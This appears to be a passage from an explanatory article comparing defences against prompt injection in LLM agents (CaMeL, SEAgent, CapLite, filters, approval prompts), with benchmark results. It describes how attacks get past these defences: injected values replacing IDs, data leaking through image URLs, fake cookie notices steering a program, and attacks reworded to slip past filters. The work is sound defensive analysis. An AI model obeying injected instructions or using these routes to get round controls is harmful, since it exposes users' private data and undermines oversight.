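*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms of control flow and data flow. *Control flow* is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. *Data flow* is which values go into those actions. The fixed program protects the control flow, but protecting the data flow depends on the rules in step 5.

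Ji and colleagues attacked the data flow in their smart-home example. The owner asked CaMeL to give his daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL made a correct plan, but an injection in the message replaced the ID, and the attacker got access. A rule against taking IDs from messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's request, which depended on one.

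A similar gap could reopen the assistant's image leak. If the user asks the assistant to compare a supplier's offer with the contract, a quarantined model has to read both, and instructions in the offer could make it write contract text into an image URL. The harness would need a rule that treats displaying an answer as a way of sending data.

### How CaMeL performs in tests

Most recent comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival defence. They agree that very few attacks get past CaMeL, but that it fails at many ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, November 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It tests five defences on 15 open models, 13 of them small, using 929 attack scenarios per model from the AgentDojo benchmark.

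| Defence | What the agent's own model writes | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 (16.7%) | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 676 (4.9%) | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 435 (3.1%) | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned path and a checklist | 214 (1.5%) | 35.7% | 28,100 |
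| CaMeL | A program | 20 (0.1%) | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan that fixed rules check | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Of the 20 attacks that succeeded against CaMeL, 17 were on a single small model. This test used fixed attack text, but tests with other attacks on eight of the models gave similar results for CaMeL.

The completion rate is low partly because the small models program poorly. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of CaMeL runs ended without a working program, and on one model 68% did. Among the Gemma-4 models, this failure rate fell from 22.9% for the smallest to 3.3% for the largest.

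Defences can still reduce the number of ordinary tasks that stronger models complete. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its attack program rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only feedback on whether the injection had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest loss of ordinary tasks on four of the five models. Several of the researchers had worked on three of the competing defences.

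Some tasks don't suit a plan made in advance. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. A planner that isn't allowed to read the list can't determine which actions to include. The request "Deal with my mail" would cause the same problem for the workplace assistant.

Controlling a computer through its screen is harder still, because the agent normally looks at the screen before each click. Foerster and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CaMeL, had the planner write a program with branches for everything that might appear. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and the best configuration kept 57% of a leading model's performance. Attackers could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the program down a branch written for real cookie notices. The researchers left out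 CaMeL's security rules because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

CaMeL is also slow. In *AttriGuard* (2026), the average task on Gemini 2.5 Flash took 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 without it, and CaMeL used more than ten times as many input tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a smaller increase, 2.8 times for the median task on GPT-4o. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a few tasks with many repair attempts can greatly raise an average without affecting the median.

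### A framework that tracks information flow

Ji and colleagues published their own defence, SEAgent, in January 2026. It doesn't require a plan and uses *mandatory access control*, in which the system enforces fixed rules whatever an individual program tries to do.

While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and reference databases, and the information passing between them. Each tool has labels that describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are trusted and private. Before a tool call runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to it with a list of rules. Depending on which rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, denies it or asks the user.

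One published rule blocks any write or execute operation of moderate or higher sensitivity if unfiltered outside information contributed to it. Another stops the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. Other rules cover poisoned databases and agents from unverified sources.

SEAgent stopped every attack in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 39.1% of the time on AgentDojo and between 7% and 80% of the time on InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack. Ji and colleagues tested attacks through untrusted agents only in a case study, because no large benchmark existed.

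The tests of SEAgent's accuracy and speed used different tasks. In one test, SEAgent got 68% to 75% of tool calls right, compared with 63% to 79% for the unprotected agent, and wrongly blocked only two legitimate tasks. That test ran without the component that carries information from one exchange to the next. With that component, average accuracy was 68.3% compared with 73.0%, but on two-tool tasks it fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. Single-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8 and used about 35% more tokens.

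In a test with several agents, SEAgent completed slightly more tasks than the baseline and used about a third fewer tokens, but it ran without its rules because the tools were simulated and had no labels. The result shows that SEAgent's memory system works well in long conversations, but not how its rules would affect performance there.

If the workplace assistant's maker labels the mailbox as unfiltered outside information and sending mail as moderately sensitive, SEAgent will block every reply to a message the assistant has just read. The maker could change the rule so that SEAgent prompts the user instead, or add an exception for known addresses. The picture leak would need its own rule, because SEAgent checks tool calls and the picture address is part of the answer. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule.

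### Filters and better-trained models

A filter or a better-trained model makes each hostile email less likely to work, but an attacker whose first email is caught can reword it and try again. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. Closing every route by which data can leave the system limits what an attacker can achieve, however many emails they send.

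Ma and colleagues measured the effect of rewording attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack with the standard text, but 28.0% succeeded after the program had rewritten them. Rewritten attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. In the vaguer tasks, an injection can look like ordinary data. PIGuard and another filter also cut the number of completed ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half.

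*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on a small set of new attacks, which succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence. The PromptArmor filter reduced this to 7.5% with 90% of tasks completed, while CaMeL reduced it to 2.5% with only 27.5% completed. All the rates are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference between the two defences may be only two attacks. For an assistant that summarises public web pages, the filter is the more sensible choice. For one that can send confidential contracts, even a small remaining chance of a successful attack matters more, because the attacker can keep trying.

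Better training and rules about tools also work well together. A better-trained model will write fewer false summaries, which rules about tools cannot prevent, and those rules still hold when the model fails.

### Who writes the rules?

CaMeL and SEAgent need somebody to decide what each tool may do with which data. Ji and colleagues used an LLM to label the tools and had people correct the labels. Labeling a few dozen tools this way is manageable, but new tools need labels too, and the labels don't change while the agent runs.

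Xu and colleagues found that permissions were both too loose and too strict when the agent's own model wrote them for each request. The permissions that models wrote for Progent let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, and also blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes the agents tried to make under attack. Larger models didn't write safer permissions. In the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because larger models also followed injections more often.

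Their alternative, CapLite, derives the rules from the tools' written descriptions. The model has to commit to its changes before it reads any tool result. Ordinary software then accepts a recipient, amount or destination only if the user stated it in the request or confirmed it. CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent but completed less than half as many ordinary tasks.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) enforces the rules while the model is still composing its tool call. It uses diffusion language models, which repeatedly revise a whole passage. With correct rules for each task, no attacks succeeded, even when the attacker adapted. The paper separately tests rules chosen by an LLM. Because the zero result depends on accurate rules, enforcing them during generation doesn't remove the work of writing them.

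### Approval prompts

When a rule can't determine whether an action is legitimate, most of these designs ask the user. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about tired or overloaded reviewers. SEAgent's prompt blocks the action by default but also offers to always allow the same pattern, so a user annoyed by repeated prompts can permanently open an attack path with one click.

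Products are also under pressure to ask users for permission less often. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic has made auto mode, which asks much less often, the default on several plans of its coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode may well be safer than prompts that nobody reads, but a designer can no longer assume a person has looked at each action.

A confirmation prompt is more useful if it appears rarely and contains facts that the attacker can't write. "Send this reply?" is easy to approve without thinking. The user has more reason to stop if the prompt says, "This message contains text from a private contract. The address comes from an email you received today." The harness can write the second prompt only if it has tracked where the text and the address came from, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

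### Attacks that stay within permitted actions

All these designs restrict what an agent does, so they offer little protection when an attacker uses false information to misdirect a permitted action. If a supplier's email gives a fraudulent bank account and the user asks the assistant to prepare a payment to the account in the email, her request authorises the fraud. CapLite would ask her to confirm the account number, but she may have no way of telling that it is wrong.

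An attacker can mislead the user through the assistant's answer alone, without getting the assistant to take any action. Xu and colleagues excluded 20 AgentDojo scenarios per model from their attack count because the attacker only wanted a certain sentence in the answer, which CapLite doesn't defend against. Meta also says that its Rule of Two doesn't cover misinformation in a response. The assistant could show the original sentence beside its summary, which would help the user notice a false date, but reading both would take up some of the time the summary saved her.

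The table compares the changes for the workplace assistant.

| Design change | Link removed | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop to the sender's privileges | Outside text using the user's authority | No file lookup or reply after reading outside mail in the same session | Text with the wrong source label, or a display that the rule leaves out |
| Close the ways out: no outside fetching by the preview server, no clickable links, no send tool | Private text reaching the internet | No outside previews or links, and the user sends replies by hand | A way out that nobody listed |
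| Rule of Two with approval before sending | Unattended mail to outsiders | The user checks every draft | Careless approval, or an overlooked way out |
| CaMeL | Outside text choosing the actions | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9% on mostly small models, with about three to ten times the tokens | False values in permitted actions, and missing rules |
| CapLite | Outside text choosing the recipient, amount or destination | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 28.1% on the same models | False message text and answers |
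| SEAgent | Untrusted data leading to sensitive tool calls | Labels and rules to maintain, and possibly no replies to outside mail | Wrong labels, and actions that no rule covers |
| Filter or better-trained model | None, but the model obeys less often | Small to severe loss of ordinary tasks, depending on the filter | New wording and repeated attempts |
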